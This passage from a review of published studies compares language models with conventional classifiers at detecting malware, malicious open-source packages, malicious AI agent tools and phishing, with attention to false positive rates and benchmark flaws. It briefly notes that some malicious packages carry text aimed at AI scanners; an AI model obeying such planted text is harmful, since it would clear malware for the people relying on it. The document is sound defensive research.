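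Other researchers have trained language models on programs instead of ordinary text. In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) built models that could take in very long stretches of a program's code. The models had about 60 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Some of them first learned to predict missing or upcoming pieces of code from about 800,000 programs, much as a chatbot's model first learns from text. The researchers then trained the models on 25,000 files to detect malware and tested them on 8,000 later files, half of them malicious.

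The best model was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for MalConv, a much smaller neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. That gap is about 24 files out of 8,000, and the 97.3% is the best result from 32 versions of the new models, so the gap may well be luck. MalConv was also four to seven times as fast. Preparing the input widens the difference in speed, because decompiling a piece of malware took 14 seconds on average, while extracting the bytes of its code took a few thousandths of a second.

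The larger models had a clearer advantage in describing malware. When they had to list what a malicious program does, the overlap between the best model's list and the correct one averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for MalConv. The researchers had removed packed and encrypted files from the collection, reasoning that an antivirus company would unpack such files before analysis. They concede that some malware can't be unpacked, and a detector of this kind would have little to analyze in those files.

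*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes another small model of this type, which reads up to 50,000 bytes of a file. On 30,233 files it caught 98.6% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. It made 113 fewer mistakes than AvastNet, the better of two older neural networks tested on the same files. But its false positive rate was still about 20 times that of the conventional classifier Saul and colleagues used, though on different files.

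### Trident: rules, votes and a year of new malware

Saul and colleagues got the best results of these teams by giving the language model a smaller role. They used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs dated by first appearance, and found sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign programs. They trained the system on files from September 2019 or earlier, tuned it on files from October, and then tracked its performance up to September 2020 without retraining it.

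Gemini mainly wrote the detection rules described earlier. Of its 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed the researchers' checks, which included raising no false alarms on the first month's benign files. Grouping near-duplicate rules by name left about 2,400 groups. The system counts matching groups instead of rules, because otherwise one suspicious act covered by 155 similar rules would count 155 times.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
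|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone, on 1,000 reports | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Neurlux, an older neural network for sandbox reports | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Model-written rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini judging uncertain files | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Decision trees on static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, the full system | 96.4% | 0.03% |

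Used alone, the rules flag any file that matches at least one group. Using Gemini to check files that match one to six groups cut false alarms by 85%, even though Gemini has a high false positive rate of its own. False alarms fell because a benign file in this range is now flagged only if Gemini also classifies it as malicious, and Gemini's check is fairly different from the rules.

The full system adds a conventional decision-tree classifier that uses static features. The trees, the rules and Gemini each get one vote, but the system doesn't call Gemini if the trees and the rules agree. If the rules are inconclusive and the other two disagree, the trees' score breaks the tie. A score of 0.5 is enough to flag the file if Gemini classifies it as malicious, but the score must be at least 0.99 if Gemini classifies it as benign. This tie-break decided only 1.2% of verdicts.

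Voting works here because the detectors fail on different files. The rules mostly missed malware with very short sandbox reports, either because the program had crashed or, in the researchers' view, because it had detected the sandbox and done nothing. Neither problem affects static features. The trees mostly missed malware that had changed since their training. They missed 3.6% of malware from families (groups of related malicious programs) they had trained on in October 2019, and 15.3% by September 2020. For the rules with Gemini's second opinion, the figure stayed between 3 and 7% all year.

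Both the trees and the rules did worse on new families. In October 2019 the trees missed half of the malware from families absent from their training data, and the rules missed about a quarter. The rules did better than the trees on new families in 11 of the 12 months, though the gap was small in several. The researchers attribute this to malicious behaviour changing more slowly than static features. The trees missed one program from a family that appeared four months after training, but the rules caught it because it behaved like three older families.

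Over the year, the trees' F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's started and ended at 0.975. But for the first eight months, the trees on their own scored one or two points higher than the rules with Gemini. A team that retrains its classifier at least twice a year might therefore never see the drop that makes the rules compare so well.

The BODMAS files are also years older than Gemini 3 Pro, which may have been trained on some of them or on articles about them. To check for this data leakage, the researchers collected malware samples that first appeared in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new rules from 4,307 of these samples and tested the rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% on the BODMAS files.

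That is good evidence that the rules' recall did not depend on memorised samples. The check covered only the rules, not the full system or Gemini's own verdicts. It also did not measure drift, because the samples for writing and testing the rules both came from 2026. It gives no false positive rate because the researchers could not get new benign files, which are often under copyright. The main test may have a problem with benign files as well. Sandbox reports were available for 87% of the malware in BODMAS but only 53% of the benign programs, and the benign programs without reports may not resemble the rest.

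### Exam questions about malware

Some benchmarks test whether a model understands a sandbox report, without asking it for a verdict. The best known is *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. Its malware part has 609 multiple-choice questions about reports on Windows malware, including ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable antivirus software. Llama 3.2 90B drafted the questions, and security experts checked and edited them. A question can have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and no others.

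The models answered 23 to 34% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 0.6 to 4.3% for random guessing, depending on the guessing method. Cyber Security News reported 15 to 28% when the benchmark came out. The difference is due to a bug in the scoring code, which a group at Microsoft found and Deason and colleagues fixed. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. Cutting the reports down to a short list of fields made no significant difference to the scores.

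Few later scores exist, and none for the strongest models of 2026. Deason and colleagues ran their tests before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out. In *CT0* (2026), several small models scored between 17 and 26% on 478 of the questions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skipped the malware part because a full prompt can run to 128,000 tokens, and its models were trained on inputs of at most 8,000.

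Other evidence suggests that newer models are much better at this kind of work. In July 2026 the research group SentinelLabs gave several of them an eight-stage investigation of Fast16, an old sabotage malware, in which new evidence kept contradicting the model's earlier conclusions. According to MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in three runs. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 analysed individual pieces of evidence well, but all stalled. The 23 to 34% range is therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

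Neither test measures false alarms. Every CyberSOCEval report comes from malware, so a model that assumed every program was malicious would lose no marks and might even gain some. The short version of the reports also includes the sandbox's own verdict and threat score, which Saul and colleagues deliberately removed from their own data. *MalCVE* (2025) measured accuracy on 3,839 files from a malware collection, so its accuracy figure is only recall, the share of malware detected.

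Deason and colleagues warn against using the scores to predict how well a model will perform in deployment. The exam is better suited to comparing models for an analyst who already knows that a file is malicious and wants to find out what it does.

### When a language model is worth adding

The case for using a language model is weakest for Windows programs that a conventional classifier can judge from static features. Such classifiers can learn from large collections of labelled files and take a fraction of a second to judge a program. No general language model working alone clearly beat one in these tests. A 2026 model might do better than Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model with a measured false positive rate, but it would need a rate almost 90 times lower than Gemini's to match the decision trees in the Trident study.

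Trident shows that a language model can still improve on a good classifier, but by less than the comparison with untrained or ageing classifiers suggests. The fairest comparison is with the decision trees that the researchers retrained every month, adding labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. They describe this labelling as expensive, but it averaged fewer than 70 files a month in their collection. At the published rates, if 1% of a million files were malicious, the retrained trees would miss 420 malicious files and raise 792 false alarms, while Trident would miss 360 and raise 297. Trident raised only about ten false alarms in the whole test, so the exact ratio between the two false alarm counts is uncertain.

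That improvement requires a sandbox report for every file. A run can take five minutes or more, so a million five-minute runs would take over nine years of sandbox time. Saul and colleagues expect that a company would use faster checks to deal with the easy files first. A team that already sandboxes suspicious attachments is doing most of this work anyway, and Gemini has to judge only the files on which the rules and the trees disagree. Such a team gains the most from adding a model, especially if it cannot retrain its classifier often.

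Scripts are the other promising case, because the models did well on them without any labelled examples. However, even the fastest of the five PowerShell models took about a minute per script, including writing an explanation. That is far too long to delay a script that is about to run, but acceptable for one that an analyst would otherwise have to read.

The models' explanations may be useful even when another detector gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues had the models mark the malicious lines in each script, deleted those lines (15 to 29% of the total), and resubmitted the rest to VirusTotal. The share of security products that flagged the scripts fell from 40% to between 13 and 17%. So the models often marked the right code, although deleting random lines would also have had some effect, which the researchers did not test. The models rarely marked all of the malicious code, since between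 74 and 87% of the scripts still set off at least one product. An analyst can start with the marked lines, but the rest of the script may also contain malicious code.

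## Accuracy tests on open-source packages

Programmers build most software on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can publish a package, and installing one can run its code immediately. Attackers therefore upload malicious packages, often with names one typo away from the name of a popular package.

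Language models should classify packages more accurately than compiled programs. Most packages contain readable source code, as PowerShell scripts do, and Llama 3.3 did much better on those scripts than on decompiled programs. Packages also come with a description and comments in ordinary language, so a model can compare what the package is supposed to do with what its code does. But in a malicious package the attacker writes the description and comments too, and some malicious packages already contain text aimed at AI scanners.

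### Why false alarms are costly for a registry

PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files that year, or about 75,000 a week. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise roughly 750 false alarms a week. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer and a handful of volunteers to deal with them.

For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic researcher. They report that administrators considered even a false positive rate of 0.01% too high. At the time, PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, so at a minute each, reviewing the malicious packages alone would take all of that time. PyPI introduced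 automatic malware checks in 2020 but switched them off two years later because of false positives.

When a registry acts on a false alarm, it harms everyone who uses the package. In July 2025 npm wrongly marked Stylus, a legitimate package, as malware and replaced it with an empty placeholder. Other projects could not build for about 12 hours, according to Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*. The trigger was a ban on an associated maintainer account that had published an unrelated malicious package. A language model's false alarm would do the same damage if the registry acted on it automatically.

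### Thirteen models on Python packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and 12 open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to classify files as malicious or not. The tests covered 190 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The five kinds of prompt included a plain question, a question with worked examples, and a majority vote over several answers.

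Mean F1 ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was an outlier, since the next best model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.70. Most errors were false alarms, and precision was below 50% in 51% of the combinations. The test had 10 malicious files and 93 benign ones, so a model that caught all the malware would have to flag at least 11 benign files (12%) for its precision to fall below 50%.

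The models' average F1 fell from 0.74 with a plain question to 0.23 when the prompt included worked examples. With examples, 11 of the 13 models scored between 0.14 and 0.22, and a program that flagged every file would have scored 0.18.

Some results look more like technical faults than classification errors. With majority voting, Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.00, 0.67 and 1.00 at the three temperatures. Only three of the 190 combinations caught fewer than half of the malicious files, and those three caught none. The most common high score, 0.92, is impossible if a model gives a verdict on all ten malicious files, so the scoring probably left out some responses. In the study's other task, 30% of responses were unusable because of timeouts, formatting problems or other errors.

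### Which signs models miss and which they invent

In that other task, the models had to identify what made a package malicious. Human labellers had marked 370 malicious packages using a set of 47 indicators, such as running a shell command, grouped into seven categories. Weighted by label frequency, F1 was 0.69 for categories and 0.48 for indicators. About 70% of the indicators the models reported were correct, but the models found only 41% of the indicators present.

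Qwen 3 4B, one of the smallest models, made both kinds of error on a package called cipherbcrypt. The package's labels were computational obfuscation (using calculations to hide code) and data exfiltration (sending stolen data out). The model reported different kinds of obfuscation and exfiltration, so it had the right categories but the wrong indicators. It also reported a payload dropper (code that downloads another harmful program), which was not among the labels.

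Across all the models, 84% of payload dropper reports were false positives. Ryan and colleagues think models react to familiar commands without following what the program does with them, so they mistake harmless downloads for attacks. The models more often missed signs that depend on context. They overlooked 97% of combosquatting cases, in which an attacker adds a word to a popular package's name, and 88% of decoy features that make a package look useful.

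Some of these misses were unavoidable. One indicator was a suspicious author, but the models had no record of what else the author had published. Ordinary software can check an author's history or compare a package's name with a list of popular ones. The labels also contain mistakes. In the package secretinspector, the labellers marked a disabled command, while Qwen 3 4B correctly reported one that would run.

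### What 103 files can establish

The full corpus has 4,070 packages, 3,700 of them benign. To save money, the researchers used only 2.5% of it for the detection test and took one file from each package, for a total of 103 files.

By the rule of three, a model that flags none of 93 benign files could still have a false positive rate of up to 3.2%, and a model that catches all ten malicious files could have a true recall as low as 74%. GPT-4.1 scored perfectly with four of the five prompts, but this adds little certainty because all five prompts were tested on the same files.

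The test had about ten benign files for each malicious one. Ryan and colleagues estimate the ratio on PyPI at 73 to 1 by comparing the number of packages in the registry with the number of malicious packages on record. Malware is probably much rarer among new uploads, the packages a registry would scan. The figures from Vu and colleagues imply about one malicious release in 1,000. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports about the same rate from running a conventional classifier on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that another trained classifier found 113 malicious packages among 64,348 new ones, or one in 570. The true rates are somewhat higher, since detectors miss some malware.

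With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 3.2%, precision would be 76% at a benign-to-malicious ratio of 10 to 1, 30% at 73 to 1, and 3% at 1,000 to 1. A detector could therefore score perfectly on this test and still be useless to a registry. Montaruli and colleagues' classifier raised 2.18 false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.09%, and more than half of its flags were correct. To show that a language model's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 benign files with no false alarms. For PyPI's 0.01%, it would need 30,000.

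The benign packages were also unusually short. The researchers started with 9,127 packages from the *MalGuard* collection, dropped those with fewer than 20 lines, and kept the shortest 3,700. None had more than 260 lines, although the median in the collection was 288. Choosing short packages was reasonable because the malicious ones had a median of 36 lines, and a model might otherwise have used length as a clue. But it left out the large harmless packages that a registry scanner would have to judge.

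The test also gives little evidence of how well the models detect malicious code hidden in a big, trusted package. In July 2026 attackers added such code to new versions of @asyncapi/specs, an established npm package (Microsoft, 2026). Longer packages seem harder for the models, which were worse at naming indicators in malicious packages with more than 34 lines.

### MalTotal: showing the model only the suspicious code

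Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *MalTotal*, published in August. Their system uses ordinary software to find calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or send data. It then traces each call back to the code that supplies or controls it, and gives the model only those excerpts. On 2,168 code repositories, this cut the cost of the model from $86.25 to $5.19. On Python packages, it also raised recall from 91.2% to 96.9% and lowered precision by about one percentage point. However, the model can't detect an attack outside the excerpts, such as one in another package that the code depends on.

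The researchers compared five models on Python and JavaScript packages. The false positive rates below are calculated from the models' precision and recall, assuming every model judged all 6,444 Python and 9,545 JavaScript packages.

| Model | Python recall | Python false positive rate | JavaScript recall | JavaScript false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 1.3% | 91.9% | 3.1% |
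| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.9% | 4.3% | 88.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 4.2% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.2% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 14% | 91.3% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the five models, raised by far the most false alarms. It also flagged too many harmless programs when Saul and colleagues gave it sandbox reports. Zhao and colleagues developed their system with DeepSeek-V3, so their prompts may suit Gemini less well, but a newer model is clearly not always a better detector.

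MalTotal, using DeepSeek-V3, had an F1 of 0.963 on Python packages, barely ahead of the MalGuard classifier's 0.955. MalGuard caught slightly less malware but had a lower false positive rate than MalTotal, about 2.7%. In MalGuard's own earlier test on new PyPI uploads, the rate was only 0.05%, so a benchmark can also make a detector look much worse than it is in use. MalTotal's lead was larger on JavaScript, where the best older tool had an F1 of 0.854.

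To check for data leakage, Zhao and colleagues collected 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were already out. On the new Python packages, recall fell from 96.9% to 92.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 97.0% to 91.0% for GPT-4o. On JavaScript, DeepSeek-V3's recall rose by 3.6 points and GPT-4o's fell by 1.5. So memorised samples don't explain most of the performance. Leakage could explain the Python drops, but the new packages came from a different source and may have been harder to detect. The researchers did not run this check on the other three models.

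MalTotal then scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories, chosen because their popularity looked suspicious. It flagged 1,553, at a total cost of $338. Human reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and rejected 502, many of them legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring. The other 487 were openly labelled as material for security testing, research or malware collection. Precision was therefore 36%, or 68% if those 487 count as correct. Recall is unknown because the reviewers looked only at flagged repositories.

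### Scanners for the tools that AI agents install

AI agents can also install outside code as tools for tasks such as sending email or searching a database. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) tested six scanners, three of which use a language model, on such tools. The researchers had coding models write 1,300 malicious tools covering 13 kinds of behaviour, then hid the same sort of code in 5,727 real tools. They measured false alarms on 1,147 repositories of benign tools.

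| Scanner | Malicious tools caught | Real tools with hidden malicious code caught | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Any of the six scanners | 74% | 92% | 66% |

Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners flagged real tools about equally often whether or not they contained hidden malicious code, so a flag was almost no evidence that a tool was malicious. Two of the researchers inspected 200 benign tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

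Cisco's scanner was much more useful. It caught 80 to 90% of the real tools that secretly copied data, with hardly any false alarms, but none of those that inserted false database records or took over the graphics processor. Some of the test behaviours are hard to call malicious from the code alone. For example, one was taking more than a minute to respond, which a badly written tool might also do.

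Flagging a tool if any scanner flagged it gave the highest accuracy, 81%, even though this rule also flagged two-thirds of the benign repositories. This was possible only because 86% of the test items were malicious.

### Should models flag packages but not explain them?

Ryan and colleagues conclude that models should flag packages for human review, but that people should not trust them to explain what a package does. Flagging for review is practical for a company that checks only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues monitored 1,596 packages for a multinational company, with their classifier's threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, and got 1.24 false alarms a day. Flagging would not work for PyPI, which has 20,000 releases a week, because a model that flagged 12% of benign packages would send its administrators about 2,400 false alarms a week.

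Human review also protects a legitimate author only if the reviewer investigates. In January 2018 an automated system at npm linked an author to a spammer who had copied one of the author's README files. npm later reported that an employee acted on the flag without investigating and removed all of the author's packages.

The evidence against using explanations is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 0.3% of responses listed exactly the right indicators, but packages often had eight or nine of them, and 92% of responses named at least one correctly. One correct indicator is a poor account of what a package does, but it gives an analyst a reasonable place to start reading. Ryan and colleagues say that over 80% of responses would need a high or critical amount of work from an analyst, but they based this on the type of error in each response and did not time any analysts.

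They also recommend small, cheap models, because larger ones were not significantly better at naming indicators. But the trend favoured larger models, and twelve models are too few to rule out a real advantage. GPT-4.1 did far better than all 12 open models at detection, which is the task they recommend giving to models.

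## Accuracy tests on phishing emails and websites

Most phishing is ordinary language written to persuade people, and in published tests the better language models catch most of it. But their false positive rates range from about 2% to over 40%, depending on the model, the prompt and the language of the email.

Phishing detection covers four tasks: judging the text of an email, judging a web address on its own, judging a page from its code or a screenshot, and checking whether a page imitates a brand at an address the brand does not own. The brand check has the firmest basis, because an attacker can copy a company's login page perfectly but can't put it on the company's domain without breaking in. The text of an email offers no comparable evidence, because a fraudster can use the same words as a real supplier.

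### The brand check, step by step

*Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT* (Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatPhishDetector, an early system of this kind. An automated browser opens a link, follows any redirects, and saves the final address, a screenshot and the page's code. It saves the code after the page's scripts have run, because some phishing pages use scripts to build their contents. The system then prompts the model to look for tricks such as a fake account problem or an unexpected prize, name the brand, compare the page's domain with the brand's real one, and state whether the page is phishing and whether its domain is suspicious. The system flags the page if either answer is yes.

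One fake page in the test looked like Amazon's login page. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, identified the brand as Amazon and reported that the domain wasn't Amazon's and appeared to be a college's. It also flagged that the login form sent its data to a file that Amazon's real login doesn't normally use. It answered yes to both questions and rated the risk 9 out of 10.

GPT-4, working from text alone, flagged a genuine login page at the British telecoms company TalkTalk as phishing because the address ended in a 360-character string of parameters. Long strings like this are common on real login pages. The model had correctly identified the domain as TalkTalk's and found no tricks on the page.

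Koide and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 phishing sites, collected in March and April 2023, and 1,000 genuine ones. With GPT-4V, it raised 13 false alarms and missed four phishing sites, giving a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 99.6%. With the same false positive rate of 1.3%, precision would be about 44% if 1% of pages were phishing. GPT-4 caught 98.4% of the phishing sites when it had the code and visible text, but 75.5% when it had only the address.

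The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers chose phishing sites that displayed a known brand or used tricks like those listed in the prompt. The genuine sites belonged to imitated brands or came from the 2,000 most popular domains, which a model is likely to recognize. Even so, at least 11 of GPT-4's 17 false alarms involved a genuine domain that it failed to match to the brand. It flagged AliExpress's American domain, a second domain of the internet company Cloudflare, and a long address at Australia's Commonwealth Bank. Koide and colleagues suggest giving the model a list of genuine addresses, which would fix many of these errors. The list could also help it catch some phishing sites it missed, such as a fake American Express insurance site whose domain contained the company's name.

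### Newer models on phishing websites

*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 19,131 phishing sites from 2024. Six language models received each page's address, code and screenshot, and could answer "uncertain". Ji and Kim also tested two older neural networks, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, which compare logos with a reference list. The figures for both are from the versions with an extended list.

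| Detector | Phishing flagged | Phishing "uncertain" | Genuine flagged | Genuine "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama | 70.1% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 47.2% | 0.3% | 39.5% | 43.2% |
| Janus | 13.9% | 73.1% | 0.8% | 50.6% |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
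| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 appears to perform best, but its results depend on how the system handles uncertain pages. If the system lets them through, it catches 94% of phishing sites and flags 3% of genuine ones. Blocking them raises those rates to 99% and 25%. With uncertain pages blocked, Gemini catches 97% of phishing sites and flags 11% of genuine ones. The false positive rates are rough because there were only 243 genuine sites. GPT-4.1's 3% rate represents seven sites, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%.

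The older detectors raised very few false alarms but missed more than half of the phishing pages. They can only recognise logos on their list, and the original lists covered 53 of the 253 brands in the collection. Ji and Kim added 190 more brands, but this helped only a little. PhishIntention also needs a login form, and fewer than half of the phishing pages had both a logo and a form.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini flagged genuine sites as phishing 22 times. Their explanations mentioned that the page asked for data in all 22 cases, and mentioned a suspicious address in 19. Every login page asks for data, so this is a poor warning sign unless the address is also wrong. When the two models judged a phishing page genuine, they usually found no clear warning signs and often found something reassuring. Gemini sorted the explanations into these categories, so the counts are approximate.

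Ji and Kim also tested how well the models named the imitated brand. Gemini named it correctly for 94% of screenshots, 84% of logos, 72% of pages given as code, and 30% of web addresses. Giving a model more information often lowered its accuracy. With the address and code added to the screenshot, GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 92%, and Llama from 89% to 74%. Leftover text in the code can mislead a model. When GPT-4.1 had only the code of a fake DHL page, it named a webinar service mentioned in the page's title.

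In Ji and Kim's tests, including a worked example in the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. It lowered DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy on screenshots from 88% to 70% and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. Raising the temperature barely affected Gemini's accuracy but lowered DeepSeek-VL2's by about 11 percentage points. Ji and Kim therefore recommend giving the model a screenshot at temperature zero and using the page's code as a backup.

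These results support having the model name the brand from the screenshot and ordinary software check the address against a list of that brand's domains. A long address doesn't make this check less accurate, but someone has to keep the list up to date. Pages that imitate no brand need another method. Koide and colleagues found 32 of these among their 1,000 phishing sites, and GPT-4 missed one that posed as an insurance survey.

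### Accuracy on emails

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (December 2025) shows how much the mix of emails affects the results. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 genuine emails, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. The researchers then tested three prompts on 20 phishing and 180 genuine emails, a mix closer to real mail. Precision, the share of flagged emails that were actually phishing, averaged only 68% across the nine combinations of model and prompt.

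The simplest prompt asked only for a classification. Another listed five warning signs: an urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or senders, requests for sensitive information, odd grammar, and a lack of professional structure. With the list, Grok-3's recall rose from 65% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 71% to 34%. These figures imply that it flagged about 3% of genuine emails without the list and about 21% with it. The numbers are approximate, because one run on 20 phishing emails can't produce a recall of 97.5%.

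*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails with no false positives. Only 18 of those emails were genuine, so the lack of false positives may mean little. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of genuine mail would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. A detector that flagged every email as phishing would be 95% accurate on this set.

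Newer models still make false alarms, and models that make fewer can miss more phishing. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) built a dataset of 23,100 emails, made up of 3,300 originals and six rewritten versions of each. In results from a 2026 update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the subject and body, labelled 398 genuine emails as phishing and 33 phishing emails as genuine. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, made 29 false alarms but missed 1,190 phishing emails.

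### Which genuine emails get flagged

Detectors can mistake real password resets and security alerts for phishing, because phishing emails copy them. In one example from *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), the paper's detector labelled a real security alert as phishing with a confidence of 0.59. For a phishing email about a compromised password, the words that raised the score included "account", "secure", "password" and "immediate", which are also hard to avoid in a real alert.

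*Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) found that a conventional classifier also wrongly flagged some marketing emails, and points to phrases they share with phishing emails, such as "limited time" and "act now". Whether such a flag counts as a mistake depends partly on the labels, so the same detector would have quite different error rates if a dataset labelled the same advertisements "phishing" rather than "safe". Toth and colleagues labelled spam separately from genuine mail, but their models recognised only 19 to 29% of the spam and classified most of the rest as genuine.

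Legitimate invoices and urgent requests from colleagues are probably among the hardest emails to distinguish from phishing. A finance director who needs a payment approved today will write urgently, and a real invoice may come from a supplier new to the recipient. Test collections can easily omit such emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* used 1,000 synthetic examples of legitimate emails, including receipts, newsletters and meeting invitations, but its design rules banned urgent language and requests for verification or passwords. Its false positive rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would flag the legitimate emails most likely to be confused with phishing.

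In 98.4% of the genuine emails in the main collection, the links led to the sender's own domain. This is unusual, because real companies often link to shared documents, meeting tools and other outside services. Models told to compare each link's domain with the sender's did well on the main collection, but flagged far more genuine emails in an extra set of 100 with links to other domains.

### Other languages

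The December 2025 study translated a small set of emails into three languages and measured how often each model flagged the 170 genuine ones.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

Claude flagged four of these emails in English and 52 in Bangla. It was the best of the three models in English but worse than GPT-4o in every other language, so a company with staff in Bangladesh would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the English results. Part of the increase may come from the translation, since translated emails can read oddly and the study's longer prompt lists odd grammar as a warning sign. The rate might be lower for emails originally written in Bangla. The set had only nine phishing emails, too few to compare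 recall between languages.

### Different prompts, different verdicts

The instructions given to a model can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested 11 models, each with 10 sets of instructions, on 2,000 emails. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to be efficient. The same change to the instructions raised the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A company therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

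More detailed instructions did not always improve results. The best prompts in the study reached 93.7% recall with a false positive rate of 3.8%. But telling a capable model to concentrate on particular signs lowered its recall by up to 19 points, probably because it stopped using other evidence. Only four of the 110 combinations scored well on the study's measure, which penalises high false positive rates.

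A model's verdict can also change when the prompt and the email stay the same. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, a study for the security training organisation SANS, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails in six runs. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot was reliable and accurate on the emails it evaluated but skipped some. Gemini returned partial or malformed results.

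Bartell tested the public chatbots that an employee might use to check a suspicious message. A company that connects a model to its mail system can require a fixed output format and lower the temperature, which should remove some of these problems. It would still need a rule for emails the model skips. Copilot's accuracy covers only the emails it processed, and if the skipped ones were harder, its accuracy on all 2,000 would be lower.

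### What the text leaves out

An email with a password reset link is probably genuine if the employee who received it had requested it a minute earlier. Otherwise, the same words may be an attack. A language model can't tell from the text whether the employee made the request, whether the company has dealt with the sender before, or whether the sender's domain is two days old.

In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar (2026) tested the effect of giving models some of this information. They used 250 genuine emails from volunteers' mailboxes and 250 phishing emails from public and internal collections. Given only the sender, subject and body, four open models wrongly flagged between 12% and 40% of the genuine emails as phishing. The researchers then added the five most similar genuine emails from past mail and VirusTotal's reports on the domains and links. The false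 positive rate fell from 12% to 4% for Llama 4 Scout, from 22% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 36% to 10% for Mistral Saba, but only from 40% to 32% for Gemma 2. Recall stayed at 98% or higher for all four.

The improvement may be smaller in practice, because VirusTotal is more likely to have records of links from published phishing collections than of links from a new attack. The researchers also added both kinds of information at once, so the test doesn't show how much each one helped.

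Toth and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding the sender, links and attachment names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms fell from 398 to 215, and its misses from 33 to 13. But a language model had invented many of these details, under rules that gave phishing emails deceptive domains and allowed genuine ones to use official domains. The added details therefore distinguished phishing from genuine emails more clearly than they would in real mail.

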